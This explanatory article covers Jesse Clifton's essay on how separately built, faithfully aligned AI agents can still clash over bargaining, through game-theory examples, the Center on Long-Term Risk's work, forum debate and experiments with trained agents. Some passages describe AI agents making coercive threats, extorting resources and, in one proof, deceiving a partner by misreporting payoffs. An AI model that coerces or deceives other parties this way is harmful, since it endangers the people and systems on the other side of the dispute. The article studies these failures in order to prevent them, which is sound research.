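# Jesse Clifton's scenario of separately built AIs that fail to agree on how to bargain

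## What is the scenario, and why did the Center on Long-Term Risk study it?

AI systems from different developers could end up in costly conflict even if every system does exactly what its developer wants. Jesse Clifton described two ways this could happen, the equilibrium selection problem and the prior selection problem, in a short theoretical essay, *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*. He posted it on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, on 2 April 2020. Clifton worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with the worst outcomes advanced AI could cause.

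In the scenario, two developers each train a powerful AI system to act on their behalf and bargain fairly, and both succeed. Later the two systems meet in a dispute that matters greatly to both sides, but they have learned different ideas of a fair deal. Each holds out for its own terms and punishes the other for refusing them. Alternatively, one system threatens to do something terrible unless the other hands over resources. It expects the other to give in, but the other thinks it is bluffing. Either way, the dispute ends in damage that neither developer wanted, although some deals would have left both better off.

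Clifton calls the developers "principals" and the systems they deploy "agents". A principal could also be a company or a state. A deployment is multipolar when several principals each deploy powerful agents and none of them dominates.

### The basic concepts, with a shared van

A baker and a florist could together save £100 a week by sharing a delivery van. Each sends a broker to settle how to divide the saving, so the shop owners are principals and the brokers are their agents. Each broker hands in a sealed demand. If the demands add up to £100 or less, each shop gets what its broker asked for. If they add up to more, there is no deal. The baker can still save £40 by hiring a courier, but the florist saves nothing.

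A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. For example, demands of £70 for the baker and £30 for the florist form an equilibrium, because a broker who asked for more would lose the deal and one who asked for less would get less money. The same is true of £50 each, and of any other pair of demands that adds up to exactly £100 and gives the baker at least £40. All of these divisions are Pareto-optimal, which means that nobody can improve the outcome for one shop without making the other worse off. Some equilibria are not Pareto-optimal. If both brokers demand the whole £100, neither can do better by changing only their own demand, yet both shops would gain from a deal at £50 each. In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation like this one, with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict.

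To choose among the divisions, the brokers need a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for all players together. Every full division totals £100, so adding up the payoffs doesn't narrow the choice. Maximizing the payoff of the worst-off shop gives £50 each. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed maximizing the product of the players' gains over what they would have without a deal. That rule gives the baker £70 and the florist £30, because each then gains £30 and no other division yields a larger product.

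Both rules are reasonable interpretations of "fair". Suppose the baker's broker follows Nash's rule and the florist's broker gives priority to the worst-off. They demand £70 and £50, the deal collapses, and the shops end up with £40 and nothing, which is worse for both owners than either division. If the rules were swapped, the brokers would demand £50 and £30, leaving £20 unclaimed. This is a small example of the equilibrium selection problem, because each broker's demand is part of an equilibrium, but not the same one.

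The prior selection problem also requires private information. Suppose that only the baker's side knows whether the courier's offer exists. The florist's broker then has to start from some probability that the offer is real, called a prior. The baker's broker announces that the baker will take £70 or use the courier. Giving in leaves the florist £30. Standing firm brings the florist £50 if the baker is bluffing, because a bluffing baker would settle for half, and nothing if the offer is real. The florist therefore gets more on average by standing firm whenever the probability of a real offer is below 40%. Suppose the florist's broker starts at 20%, but the baker's broker believes that it starts at 60%. If the offer is real, the baker's broker holds out because it expects the florist to yield, the florist's broker stands firm, and the deal is lost. If both brokers had known that the prior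 was 20%, the baker's broker would have settled for £50, which is still better than the courier's offer.

Clifton's model is more abstract, with each principal moving by choosing a learning algorithm to deploy, and the stakes are higher than a van. He also assumes that each agent's reward function, the quantity it tries to maximise, "perfectly captures" what its principal values, which real shop owners could not assume about their brokers. This sets aside what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the task of building systems that pursue their operators' goals. Clifton does so "to separate alignment problems from coordination problems".

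Assuming that each agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal rules out misalignment as a cause of conflict. If conflict still occurs, such alignment is not enough to prevent it. Clifton concludes that developers cannot judge whether an agent is safe without knowing how the other agents it will meet form beliefs and what they count as fair. Because of this assumption, the model cannot show how much of the danger from real systems, which are imperfectly aligned, would come from coordination failures.

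### Why CLR looked to conflict

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in 2013 as a project of Swiss effective altruists, and its operations moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021, according to its *Transparency* page. Its researchers want to reduce what they call s-risks, or suffering risks. Clifton has given the organisation's definition of these as risks of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway.

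CLR's researchers worried in particular about agents that deliberately cause suffering on that scale, though it could also come about by accident. An agent might have reason to cause it because of a threat. To coerce someone, it makes sense to threaten whatever they most want to avoid, which may be suffering itself if they care about the welfare of others. Clifton's March 2021 overview for the center, *CLR's recent work on multi-agent systems*, ranks several risks of deliberately caused suffering among the largest s-risks in expectation. He considered making AI systems more cooperative one of the most promising ways to reduce them.

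Clifton granted that the case for this work is clearer for people who put reducing suffering first, but he argued that others have reasons to care too, since a war between AI systems could threaten human survival or waste resources on a huge scale. He was cautious about whether the work could succeed. He thought that preventing only the most catastrophic conflicts should be easier than preventing them and also getting everything else people want from AI. But the best approach might still be general work on alignment, and making an already misaligned system peaceful might be harder than aligning it in the first place.

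Clifton argued against leaving the problem to later AI systems, even if they will understand bargaining far better than people do. He accepted that very capable agents will often find ways to cooperate. But alignment may fail before anyone has trustworthy systems to consult, he argued, and even well-aligned early systems will face a bargaining problem when they design their successors. Those early systems may also have to act in a fast, competitive environment that leaves little time to work out solutions. He wrote that "some very smart people disagree" about the likelihood of catastrophic conflict, and the overview assumes, without trying to prove it, that the likelihood is high enough to matter.

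### The research agenda

The April 2020 essay grew out of CLR's much longer research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), which CLR released online in parts from December 2019 and in full in January 2020. Clifton defined the agenda's subject as "cooperation failures", meaning destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton expected such systems to differ from human bargainers in how well they can commit to a course of action, modify themselves, and model one another.

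The agenda begins with strategy and governance, including whether power will be concentrated or spread out. It then covers the credibility of promises and threats, followed by peaceful bargaining strategies. The remaining sections cover experiments with contemporary machine learning, the behaviour of humans who supervise or work alongside AI, and the foundations of rational agency, such as decision theory. Clifton warned that the research could backfire because a better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective.

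Much of the theory comes from the study of war. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational parties may fight for three reasons: they cannot credibly commit to a settlement, they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or the thing in dispute cannot be divided. Clifton discounted the third reason, using an example from Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each would lose *c* by fighting, so war is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If they agree on *p*, they can instead hold a lottery for the territory with the same odds. The lottery is worth *pd* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* to the second, so each does better by *c* than it would by fighting.

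The lottery works only if the countries agree on *p*, and Clifton had already identified this kind of agreement as a weak point in the agenda. There he cites a model by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay in which the two sides can always find a peaceful settlement if their losses from war would be above a certain threshold, and can find none if the losses would be below it. The result relies on a common prior, meaning that both sides start from the same probabilities over each other's private information and know that they do. Clifton asks how the parties could come to share one "without generating a regress of bargaining problems". Elsewhere in the agenda, he sketches a commitment to carry out a threat only if the other side refuses a particular split of a prize. He calls this scheme brittle because it fails when the agents use different bargaining solutions. The April essay discusses both problems.

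Clifton's overview of 2021 lists five possible causes of conflict between intelligent actors and files the selection problems under two of them.

| Cause | How it can lead to conflict | Selection problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty about the other side's resolve or strength | Agents overrate their own resolve, or fight to demonstrate it | Prior selection, as a case of incompatible beliefs |
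| Inability to commit credibly to an agreement | Neither side can rely on the other to keep a deal | None |
| Noisy observation of the other's actions | An agent punishes a betrayal that never happened | None |
| Incompatible commitments | Both sides bind themselves to demands that cannot both succeed | Equilibrium selection |
| No motive to find agreements, or a wish to do harm | Agents ignore good deals or seek to hurt each other | None |

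Only a missing motive to cooperate, or a wish to do harm, counts as a possible failure of alignment. The other four causes could lead to catastrophic conflict between agents that serve their principals faithfully, as they have between humans, so both selection problems remain even if the agents are perfectly aligned. Fearon's account matches Clifton's less closely on beliefs than on commitments. Fearon's explanation needs only private information and a reason to hide it, so it can apply even when both sides have the same prior. Clifton adds that even highly intelligent agents might have different priors, because the available data may fit many different models of another agent, especially one with an incentive to conceal what it knows.

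### What became of the work

Clifton later led CLR, stepping down as Executive Director in January 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explained that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of efforts to reduce s-risks, meaning we can't tell whether they lower or raise total suffering in expectation. The other researchers on CLR's conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board had not, and the new leaders kept the mission. Clifton moved to working part-time at CLR and part-time at the funder Polaris Ventures, where he took charge of animal welfare grants. His doubt about interventions does not affect the game theory in the 2020 essay, and he remained a co-author of a 2025 paper on bargaining between computer programs.

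Much of his recent writing is about how to act under such uncertainty. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), written with Sylvester Kollin, Anthony DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé, develops ways to set aside the consequences one has no idea how to assess and base decisions on the rest. He and his co-authors argue that this favours work with near-term benefits.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) turned towards experiments. Its *2025 Plans* gave most of the research effort to empirical work with language models, but still named conflict as a major risk factor. By the end of that year, CLR had two main agendas, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. One is about how language models come to adopt malicious personas. The other is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. CLR's *Research*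 page, which runs to late 2026, describes the 2020 agenda as still influential, especially on this bargaining work.

Clashing demands remain a concern in that work. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they notice the conflict. Safe Pareto improvements appeal to DiGiovanni partly because the agents can benefit from them without agreeing on what is fair.

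But the theory behind the worry has changed. In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni argues that "equilibrium selection" is only a vague description of the problem and does not explain why agents that can make flexible, conditional commitments would fail to coordinate. In the paper's explanation, an agent called Bob could avoid a clash with another agent, Alice, by looking at her commitments before making his own. But Alice may have arranged to demand more from anyone who looks first, because looking suggests a readiness to adapt. Bob may then prefer to commit without looking and risk a conflict, and Alice can reason the same way about him. Because each has a reason not to find out what the other will do, there is little reason to assume that their strategies will form an equilibrium. DiGiovanni prefers to ask what beliefs such agents could plausibly hold about each other's strategies.

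Private information also gets less attention now. DiGiovanni leaves it out of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) as a simplification, reasoning that including it probably wouldn't change the main implications for the most promising ways to prevent conflict.

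## How can faithful and fair-minded agents still end in conflict?

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton models the problem as a "learning game" that the principals play before their agents meet. Each principal picks a learning algorithm, a rule that turns everything an agent has observed into its next action. The principals all deploy their agents at the same time, the agents then act indefinitely, and each principal's payoff is the reward its agent collects over the long run.

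### The learning game and its two guarantees

When two principals deploy the algorithms *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the first principal's payoff is *V*₁(*σ*₁, *σ*₂). The pair is a learning equilibrium if *V*₁(*σ*₁, *σ*₂) is at least as large as *V*₁(*σ*′, *σ*₂) for every other algorithm *σ*′, and the same holds for the second principal. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the moves are whole algorithms. Clifton and Riché (2020) point out in *Towards cooperation in learning games* that agents can learn to play an equilibrium of their game without their algorithms being a learning equilibrium, because a principal might still have done better with an agent that learned differently.

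The concept comes from computer science. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) objected to the usual assumption that all agents learn by the same rule. They argued that separate designers have no reason to pick the same algorithm, so theorists should treat the choice as a move in a game between designers. They also constructed an equilibrium of learning algorithms for two agents who face an unknown game with *k* actions each. The agents first play all *k*² pairs of actions, which reveals every payoff, then compute a Nash equilibrium and stick to it. If either agent deviates, the other does whatever hurts it most. When the game has several Nash equilibria, the agents choose one with a "shared selection algorithm", which separately built agents may not have.

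Clifton would like two guarantees about the agents that principals deploy. The outcome should be optimal according to an appropriate welfare function, so that every principal can accept it as fair. The agents should also be in equilibrium, so that no principal gains by deploying a different design. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, because anyone who expects the others to keep it wants to keep it too. Real agents won't know the true payoffs in advance, so Clifton offers weaker versions, which might require a welfare-optimal equilibrium only according to the agents' current models of the world, which could be wrong, or only when the stakes are high enough.

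Whether the two guarantees are compatible depends on what the agents can observe about each other. In their June 2020 draft *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché proved that agents can satisfy both if each can verify that the other is following the agreed algorithm. The proof also requires that punishment be worse for each agent than cooperation, and that some technical conditions on how fast the agents learn be met.

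However, Shah and Marden (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Efficiency* that no algorithm can offer both guarantees across a broad class of games if each agent sees only its own actions and payoffs. They measured welfare by total payoff. Their proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 0.8 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose both players run an algorithm that always finds the highest total. One can cheat by telling its copy that it gets 0.02 instead of 0.5 and 0.9 instead of 0.8. Mutual cooperation then appears to be worth 0.52 in total and exploitation 0.9, so the algorithms settle on exploitation. The cheat gets 0.8, and the victim can't tell it was cheated.

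### Equilibrium selection: two fair plans for a game of Chicken

Even when both guarantees are attainable, there are usually many ways to attain them. This follows from the folk theorems, a family of results about games that the same players repeat indefinitely. If a sequence of moves gives each player a long-run average payoff at least as high as that player could guarantee itself whatever the others did, some Nash equilibrium produces those averages. The players follow the sequence, and if one departs from it, the others punish that player for long enough to wipe out the gain.

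Clifton's example is a lopsided version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If neither yields, both do worse than they would by yielding. The averages Clifton reports imply the payoffs in the first two rows here:

| Who yields | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 in every round | −1.5 | 2 |
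| Player 2 in every round | 5 | −1 |
| Each in turn | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Player 1 in twelve rounds for every seven in which player 2 does | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |

Player 1 can guarantee itself −1.5 by always yielding, and player 2 can guarantee itself −1 in the same way. Any mix of rounds in which player 1 yields and rounds in which player 2 yields gives both players at least that much, so every such mix is an equilibrium of the repeated game, even if the same player yields every time.

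Taking turns seems fair because both players yield equally often. Nash's rule also selects it from these mixtures if the no-deal outcome is taken to be what each player can guarantee itself. The twelve-to-seven plan seems fair because it equalises the payoffs, and someone who gives priority to the worst-off would choose it. Clifton also mentions the view that player 2 could demand more because it can make player 1 worse off than player 1 can make player 2.

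Clifton's essay doesn't calculate how often both players would refuse to yield, but the plans imply a minimum. Suppose player 1's agent takes turns and player 2's agent follows the twelve-to-seven plan. Player 1 refuses in half of the rounds and player 2 refuses in 12 out of 19, or 63%. Those shares add up to 113%, so both must refuse in at least 13% of rounds, however the agents order their moves. If player 1 strictly alternates and player 2 repeats a fixed cycle of 19 rounds, both refuse more often, in 12 rounds out of every 38.

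Punishment soon starts, because each agent sees the other refuse to yield in a round where, by its own plan, the other should have yielded. In Chicken, an agent punishes the other by no longer yielding. Once both are punishing, neither yields, although each is only enforcing a plan that would have been a fair equilibrium if both had followed it.

Clifton thinks ordinary training could produce this mismatch. Two teams might each train a population of agents until its strategies are stable and maximise some reasonable welfare function. The agents would look fair and peaceful within their own population, but the two populations would probably have settled on different equilibria. The folk theorem doesn't establish this prediction about training, so it needs to be tested with experiments.

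Agreeing on a welfare function helps but may not be enough. Clifton and Riché note that several sets of policies can maximize the same function. For instance, both principals might choose turn-taking, but one agent might expect player 1 to yield in odd-numbered rounds while the other expects it in even-numbered ones. Both agents would then refuse in half of the rounds. This mismatch should be much easier to fix than a disagreement about fairness, since neither side loses anything by adopting the other's timing. Moving from turn-taking to the twelve-to-seven plan, by contrast, reduces player 1's payoff by almost half.

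Nor does every learning game have many equilibria. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, simulated one between two designers of pricing software. Each designer chose how fast its algorithm learned, how often it experimented and how much weight it gave to future profits. With 1,000 possible settings each, there were a million pairs to simulate. They found exactly one Nash equilibrium, with prices only slightly above the competitive level. Other pairs of settings earned the firms far more, but to reach those the designers had to choose their settings together. (For customers, their failure to do so was good news.)

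The firms therefore had no equilibrium selection problem, but their only equilibrium was a poor one for them. These algorithms, however, were very simple and reacted only to the rival's last price. The powerful agents Clifton has in mind are closer to the players the folk theorem assumes, who can follow long plans and punish departures from them.

### Prior selection: a threat that misfires

Private information adds a separate problem, which game theorists usually handle with Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each player has a "type", which stands for whatever that player alone knows, such as its payoffs or its ability to carry out a threat. A strategy specifies what the player does for each type it might be. The players share a prior over the possible types, and each takes account of its own type. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if every type of every player does as well as it can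 on average, given that prior and the other players' strategies.

The definition assumes a common prior. Clifton doubts that agents from different principals would have one unless the principals had arranged it. He points out that an agent's "beliefs" might be some complicated property of a neural network, and that many priors could be reasonable.

In Clifton's threat example, an agent called Threatener demands resources from one called Target. Threatener may be a Commitment type, which can bind itself to carrying out the threat, or a Non-Commitment type, which can't. Both sides regard an executed threat as the worst outcome. Suppose Target loses *g* by giving in and *c* if Threatener carries out the threat, and believes with probability *p* that it faces a Commitment type. Target's expected loss from refusing is then *pc*. It gives in only if *pc* is greater than *g*, so *p* must be above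 *g*/*c*.

Threatener can't see *p*, so it relies on an estimate, *q*. A Commitment type makes the threat only if it expects Target to give in, and therefore only if *q* is above *g*/*c*. It ends up having to carry out the threat when

*q* > *g*/*c* > *p*.

With losses of 10 for giving in and 100 for an executed threat, the threshold is 0.1. Say Threatener puts Target's credence at 0.3. It reasons that Target will compare a certain loss of 10 with an expected loss of 30, and will pay. But Target's credence is really 0.05, so Target sees an expected loss of only 5 and refuses. Threatener has already bound itself, and Target loses 100. For a Threatener that can commit, the possible combinations of these numbers are:

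| Threatener's estimate | Target's credence | Result | Target's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Threatener threatens and Target gives in | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Threatener makes no threat | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | Threatener makes no threat, though it would have worked | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | Threatener threatens, Target refuses, and Threatener carries out the threat | 100 |

Where the error falls matters more than its size. An estimate of 0.11 and a credence of 0.09 lead to the same disaster, but with an estimate of 0.9 and a credence of 0.2, Target gives in.

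Threatener is an extortionist, so the example is about faithful agents rather than fair-minded ones. But the same condition applies to an agent that threatens to punish what it sees as a breach of a fair deal, and the folk theorem's equilibria depend on such threats. Clifton adds that the agents could disagree about more than their priors, since they might model their encounter as different games.

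### Why watching the other agent may not help

Intelligent agents might fail to correct such mistakes even when they can observe each other. Clifton's 2021 working paper, *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, gives a reason. A model is unidentifiable if other models predict exactly the same observations. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between these models, so an agent keeps whatever prior it started with.

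Clifton illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a Responder a share of a pot of money. If the Responder accepts, they divide the pot that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. A Responder that regards any share below 0.4 as unfair might refuse such an offer because it dislikes unfairness, which Clifton represents by a penalty *F* for accepting. It might also refuse in order to build a reputation for toughness, hoping for a benefit *I* in later rounds. It accepts an unfair share only if the share is larger than *F* + *I*.

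Clifton compares two possible Responders. One cares mostly about fairness (*F* = 0.15, *I* = 0.05), and the other mostly about its reputation (*F* = 0.05, *I* = 0.15). Both refuse anything below 0.2 and accept anything above it, so a Proposer could watch a million rounds without learning which kind it faces. The Proposer and Responder then play a single round that both know is the last, so reputation no longer matters. The fairness-minded Responder now accepts anything above 0.15, and the reputation-minded one anything above 0.05.

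A Proposer that thinks the two kinds of Responder are equally likely does best by offering slightly more than 0.15, which either kind would accept. But suppose it started out 90% sure that the Responder cares about reputation. Offering slightly more than 0.05 then earns it about 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 on average, compared with 0.85 for the safer offer. So it makes the low offer, and if the Responder actually cares about fairness, both get nothing.

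Clifton admits that he biased the example by choosing a prior that heavily favours the wrong model. With these numbers, the Proposer must be about 89% sure of that model before the low offer is the better choice. The ambiguity also depends on the kind of data available, since a few one-off rounds would reveal which Responder the Proposer faced. However, agents won't always be able to run such a test, and the other side may not want them to. Clifton also expects the difficulty to grow as agents model each other's models, because more explanations then fit the same behaviour.

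The threat example has a similar gap in its data. If every Target so far has given in, a bluffer and a Commitment type have identical records, and an observer could distinguish them only if a Target refused.

### How much would a common prior fix?

According to Clifton's essay, Threatener never carries out a threat if the two agents share a prior about whether Threatener can commit, so that *p* and *q* are equal. This follows from the condition, since one number can't be both above and below the threshold, but the result is narrower than it may look.

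The harm in the example comes from Threatener's wrong belief about what Target believes. Threatener already knows its own type, so the two don't need to agree about it. If Threatener knew that Target's credence was 0.05, it wouldn't make the threat, however mistaken it thought Target was. A common prior that both sides know about would give Threatener this knowledge, but so would finding out Target's credence directly. Clifton says that incorrect beliefs about others' priors could have large downsides, and he compares them with misperception in international relations. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) presents a related theory of conflict, in which uncertainty about the other side's beliefs is a separate cause from uncertainty about its preferences or capabilities.

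A common prior also does not prevent extortion. If both agents settle on 0.3, Target gives up the resources and loses 10, even if Threatener is bluffing. If they settle on 0.05, Target keeps them. Threatener therefore prefers a high prior and Target a low one, so choosing the prior becomes a dispute over who gets the resources.

Finally, threats can fail under a common prior if Target has private information too. Clifton's example leaves this out, but suppose we change it so that most Targets lose 10 by giving in, one in ten loses 50, and only Target knows which kind it is. Both sides agree on those odds, and on a 0.3 probability that Threatener can commit. Any Target that refuses loses 30 on average, so nine in ten give in and the tenth refuses. If Threatener gains 10 when Target gives in and loses 50 when it carries out the threat, then it gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average by threatening.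 It therefore makes the threat, knowing that it will have to carry it out one time in ten, even though neither side has made a mistake.

Theories of war, including Fearon's in *Rationalist explanations for war*, have long allowed for this. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay go further by asking whether any bargaining procedure could rule out war when either side can always walk away and fight. They still assume a common prior.

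Their answer depends on what the countries don't know. If they are unsure only about how much war would harm each other, peace is possible. Suppose both know that the first country would win 60% of the time. A 60:40 division is then better than war for both, however much war would harm them. If they are unsure about each other's strength, and war would do little enough harm, every procedure leaves some chance of war. A strong country has to get more than a weak one or it will fight, but that gives a weak country a reason to pretend to be strong. AI agents would have the same incentive even if they shared a common prior.

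Political scientists have also argued about whether differing priors explain anything. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam built a model in 2004 in which two nations start with different priors about who would win a war. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, replied that explaining war this way comes close to saying that "nations fight wars because they like to". They showed that rational countries with a common prior can still reach different conclusions if each has private information, and that their beliefs can diverge further after they learn the same fact. They also asked what differing priors represent if they don't come from education, culture or experience. Smith and Stam (2006) stood by their approach and described divergent beliefs as one of the fundamental potential causes of war in their model.

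Two neural networks may treat the same evidence differently because their developers chose different architectures or because training began from different random numbers, neither of which is information about the world. Differences in training data are harder to classify. Fey and Ramsay would presumably count them as private information, much like a country's history, and a model with a common prior could then account for the resulting disagreement.

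## How was the argument received, and what have tests shown?

Few people discussed Clifton's essay when it appeared. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* has 11 points from readers' votes and 11 comments on the AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* page, compared with 93 points and 49 comments for a post by Andrew Critch. Nine later posts or comments link to the essay, including two copies of one literature review, two newsletter issues, and three by Clifton or CLR. The comments under the essay contain a substantial disagreement about whether Clifton had described the problem in the right terms.

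### Is the real problem not knowing the other agent?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of work in the field, and posted a draft in the essay's comments. He first thought that both principals wanted to maximise the same welfare function. Clifton explained that they have different goals, and that the threat of punishment deters their agents from deviating from the agreed welfare function. Shah rewrote the summary and published it in issue 94, in April 2020.

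He agreed that the problems were hard but preferred a simpler description. An agent's best action depends strongly on who its partner is. The agent may not know this, and if it guesses wrong it can do arbitrarily badly. Shah and his colleagues had already made this point about AI systems that work with people. An AI that learned by playing with copies of itself may do badly with a human, who plays differently. Clifton had mentioned similar work in a footnote, where he objected that it attributes the problem to humans not playing equilibrium strategies, since two agents can clash even if both play such strategies.

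In the comments, Shah argued that using priors and equilibria steers researchers towards solutions that work only for ideally rational agents. He also saw little benefit in the formality, since the essay proves no theorems. He added that if the principals can coordinate as closely as Clifton imagines, they could build one agent instead of two, or give both agents the same prior and equilibrium. The selection problems arise only when the agents don't know enough about each other. Even one well-informed agent might be enough to prevent the worst outcome, because a Threatener that could predict Target's refusal would never make a threat it had to carry out.

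Clifton replied that coordinating in advance is how the principals could make sure their agents know who they are dealing with. He also rejected the idea that agents could simply behave optimally, because the optimal behaviour depends on what the other players do. The agents need some rule for selecting among the equilibria, and a welfare function is a rule that every principal might accept. He had some sympathy with the worry that theorems in this framework would be useless in practice, but he expected the formal work to expose problems that would otherwise be easy to miss.

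Michael Dennis, another AI researcher, thought principals might be able to coordinate only to a limited extent. They could perhaps agree on a prior and a way of choosing equilibria, but not on what their agents should do in every situation. The agents could then still clash even if they knew a great deal about each other. Dennis also saw advantages in having many agents, since relying on one would create a single point of failure and concentrate power.

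Dennis also corrected a technical claim by Shah, that two agents can't both have complete beliefs about each other because A's beliefs about B would include B's beliefs about A, so A would need a complete belief about itself. Dennis pointed out that game theorists avoid this by giving all the agents beliefs over one shared set of possible worlds, where each world includes what every agent remembers. The agents don't need a common prior, so they can assign different probabilities to those worlds. Without one, their beliefs about each other's beliefs go on without end, but every layer is well defined. The prior selection problem is therefore at least coherent, and Shah left his claim out of the newsletter.

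The remaining dispute is mostly about where to look for a solution. Shah's description of the problem is broader and includes partners that reason badly, so it favours agents that can cope with many kinds of partner. Clifton's identifies what principals would have to settle beforehand. Dennis thought both approaches were necessary. DiGiovanni later proposed dropping the word "equilibrium" and asking what agents believe about each other's strategies, which is closer to Shah's view.

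### Would agents learn to get along after deployment?

In December 2020, Clifton asked on the same forum how people expected developers to train their systems to interact with systems from other labs. The question drew only four comments. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, guessed that developers would no longer finish training systems before deploying them. He thought powerful agents would keep learning after deployment, and so would learn from each other, though they might have trained against copies of themselves early on. He doubted that labs would arrange joint training unless people pushed hard for it, because he expected labs to guard the code of these agents closely.

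Another commenter thought that some powerful systems might learn only from real-world data, as trading algorithms do. Other labs' agents would then be part of the environment, and nobody would choose how to represent them in training. For agents that learn in simulations, the commenter expected developers to use copies of the agent itself, as they had for the game-playing systems AlphaZero and OpenAI Five.

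Clifton was most interested in dangerous situations that agents would rarely meet, and he suggested that their overseers could rehearse such encounters together in simulation, even after deployment. Rare situations are a difficulty for Kokotajlo's view because agents that clash every day over small matters have many chances to adjust, but they can't learn from a disaster that happens once.

### Experiments with small trained agents

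Clifton had predicted that separately trained agents would settle on different fair equilibria, and he helped run the first direct test. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues used a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players each choose a concert. The players want to go together but prefer different composers.

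In the lopsided version that the researchers used, both players get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach yields the higher total, while Stravinsky is better for the worst-off player. Alternating between the two gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which maximises Nash's product. All three deals are Pareto-optimal, and each can be defended on a respectable principle.

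Some of the agents learned with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method in which each agent accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns. These agents had no welfare function. Across 40 training runs, almost every pair ended up near one of the three deals, but the deal varied between runs. The researchers then compared self-play, in which an agent meets the partner it trained with, to cross-play, in which it meets an agent from another run.

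The other agents used a form of tit-for-tat with a welfare function that the researchers chose. Each learned one policy for maximising that function and another for punishing a partner that departed from it.

| Agents | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both maximising the total, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
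| Tit-for-tat, both averse to inequality, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one of each, cross-play | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros follow almost directly from the set-up, since one agent always chose Bach and the other always chose Stravinsky. The LOLA result is better evidence for Clifton's prediction because those agents picked up incompatible habits without anyone telling them which deal to prefer. Their combined payoff fell by half. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, LOLA agents from separate runs still cooperated, so separate training alone was not enough to cause the failure.

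In November 2021, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues extended the work in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They use "normative disagreement" for cases in which principals separately train agents on inconsistent welfare functions. Their second test was a modified Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid. Some coins require both agents to step on them at once, while others go to one agent alone. Collecting only the shared coins produces the highest total payoff, but one agent benefits more from them. An agent averse to inequality would sometimes let the agent that benefits less take a coin of its own.

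The researchers scored each pairing from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best possible result by either welfare function. Tit-for-tat agents with the same function scored 0.82 or 0.95. One pairing with different functions scored 0.12, because agents mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. The score was 0.92 when the roles were reversed.

A likely reason is that different principles of fairness produce incompatible demands only when each agent's principle favours its own side. If the agent that gains less takes extra coins and its partner thinks it has no right to them, the partner punishes it. If that agent takes nothing extra and its partner would have let it, neither has anything to punish. The same was true of the baker's and the florist's brokers, whose rules destroyed the deal in one arrangement and only left £20 unclaimed when they were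 swapped.

Principles may also diverge less often than these games suggest. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI safety scenarios based on six games, compares maximising the total, helping the worst-off and maximising Nash's product. The three rules select the same outcomes in 90% of the scenarios. The exceptions are all games of Chicken, and usually they differ only because the first rule produces a tie where the other two don't. But this agreement depends on the choice of games. In a symmetric game, tossing a fair coin between the two sides' favourite deals satisfies every impartial welfare function. Stastny and colleagues therefore chose asymmetric games, which are also closer to most real disputes.

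### Agents that can change their idea of fairness

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues built "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow more than one welfare function. Such an agent starts with one function from a list. If its partner departs from the expected behaviour, the agent first checks whether the partner is following another welfare function. If so, it picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behaviour it classes as real defection.

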